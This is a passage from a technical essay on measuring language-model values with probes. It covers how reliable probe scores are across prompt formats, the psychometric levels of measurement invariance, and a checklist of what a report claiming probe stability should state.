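The result also depends on what the tester wants to compare. Noël compared models instead of items, and found that differences between the four models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in evaluation-awareness scores. The reliability of the usual design, with one prompt framing, was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. A value probe might rank items well within a model but be too unreliable to rank models.

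Variance estimates from only a few formats are very imprecise. Kishore's simulation had three models, and the estimated variance between them was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to add, but there are far fewer sensible answer formats.

Different formats may also measure different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, so it keeps the answer format constant. A tester who doubts that ratings and free text are interchangeable can treat the four formats as a fixed set. The item-by-format differences that remain in the average then count as part of what the probe measures, and its reliability for order rises from 0.92 to (0.60 + 0.03) / 0.65 = 0.97. The higher figure applies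 only to those four formats.

High reliability doesn't show that a probe measures the right thing either. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated ratings, and neither the reliability figures nor the standard measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. The bias increased the variance between texts, which counts as signal. If a value probe detects topic words, that sensitivity will likewise inflate the item share of 0.60.

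### Measurement invariance in psychometrics

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in different countries. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard model, in which the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ (the intercept) is the baseline and εᵢ is noise. The questionnaire is invariant if people with the same trait have the same distribution of answers in every group. Sühr and colleagues argue that no one should read a language model's score on a human test as a human trait without checking this first.

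For a value probe, the formats take the place of the groups, and the probe's scores on several questions about one value take the place of the answers. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* sets out four levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* explains which comparisons the levels permit. Applied to formats, they would be:

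| Level | What must match between formats | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which value | Testing the higher levels |
| Metric | The loadings | Comparing correlations between values |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Comparing levels between formats |
| Strict | The amount of noise | Comparing error rates at a shared cutoff |

In the first example with family, friends, fame and luxury, every score rose by 1.5 in the rating format, which is compatible with metric invariance but not with scalar invariance. Doubling every score would have preserved the order but violated metric invariance, so rank invariance is the weaker requirement. Comparing score levels across formats can also mislead, since friends scored 1.0 in multiple choice and fame scored 1.0 in the rating format, although friends ranked above fame in both.

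Invariance tests cannot detect every shift, because researchers infer the trait from the answers and cannot observe it directly. If a format raises the scores on all security questions in proportion to their loadings, it appears as a change in the trait, and scalar invariance seems to hold. A real increase in how much the model values security would produce the same result.

Psychologists disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Didenko and colleagues summarise the dispute over surveys of cultural values. Welzel and others consider strict requirements excessive, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Didenko and colleagues based part of their benchmark on an index of emancipative values that Welzel created. According to Sokolov, whom they also cite, that index is not invariant across countries, except for its questions on reproductive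 choice.

For probes, much of the dispute disappears once the claim is precise. A tester needs equal intercepts to apply one cutoff to every format or to say that a model values security more in free text than in multiple choice, but not to rank values within one format. Meuleman's objection applies in full to the first two uses.

### A reporting checklist

A report that claims stability for a value probe should state:

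- whose preferences the probe is meant to detect, and whether the claim concerns order, levels or the probe direction;
- the exact wordings, formats and chat templates that the claim covers;
- the layer, token position and fitting method, and the data that guided these choices;
- how the items were split, and which formats were left out of the fitting set;
- the scores of the shuffled-label, random-network, text-encoder and random-direction controls, with the number of draws and their spread;
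- results for the same held-out items in the original and each changed version, from both the frozen probe and a refitted one;
- the number of items, the number of readings, and confidence intervals from resampling items;
- the agreement between probes refitted to resampled items and choices;
- the equivalence margin, the reason for it and the date it was set, with the 90 per cent interval;
- the spread of the changes in individual items, and the share of classifications that flip;
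- the variance shares with their uncertainty, and the reliability of a single format as well as of any average;
- the size of the probe's response to a deliberate change of preference, on the same scale as the changes due to wording and format.
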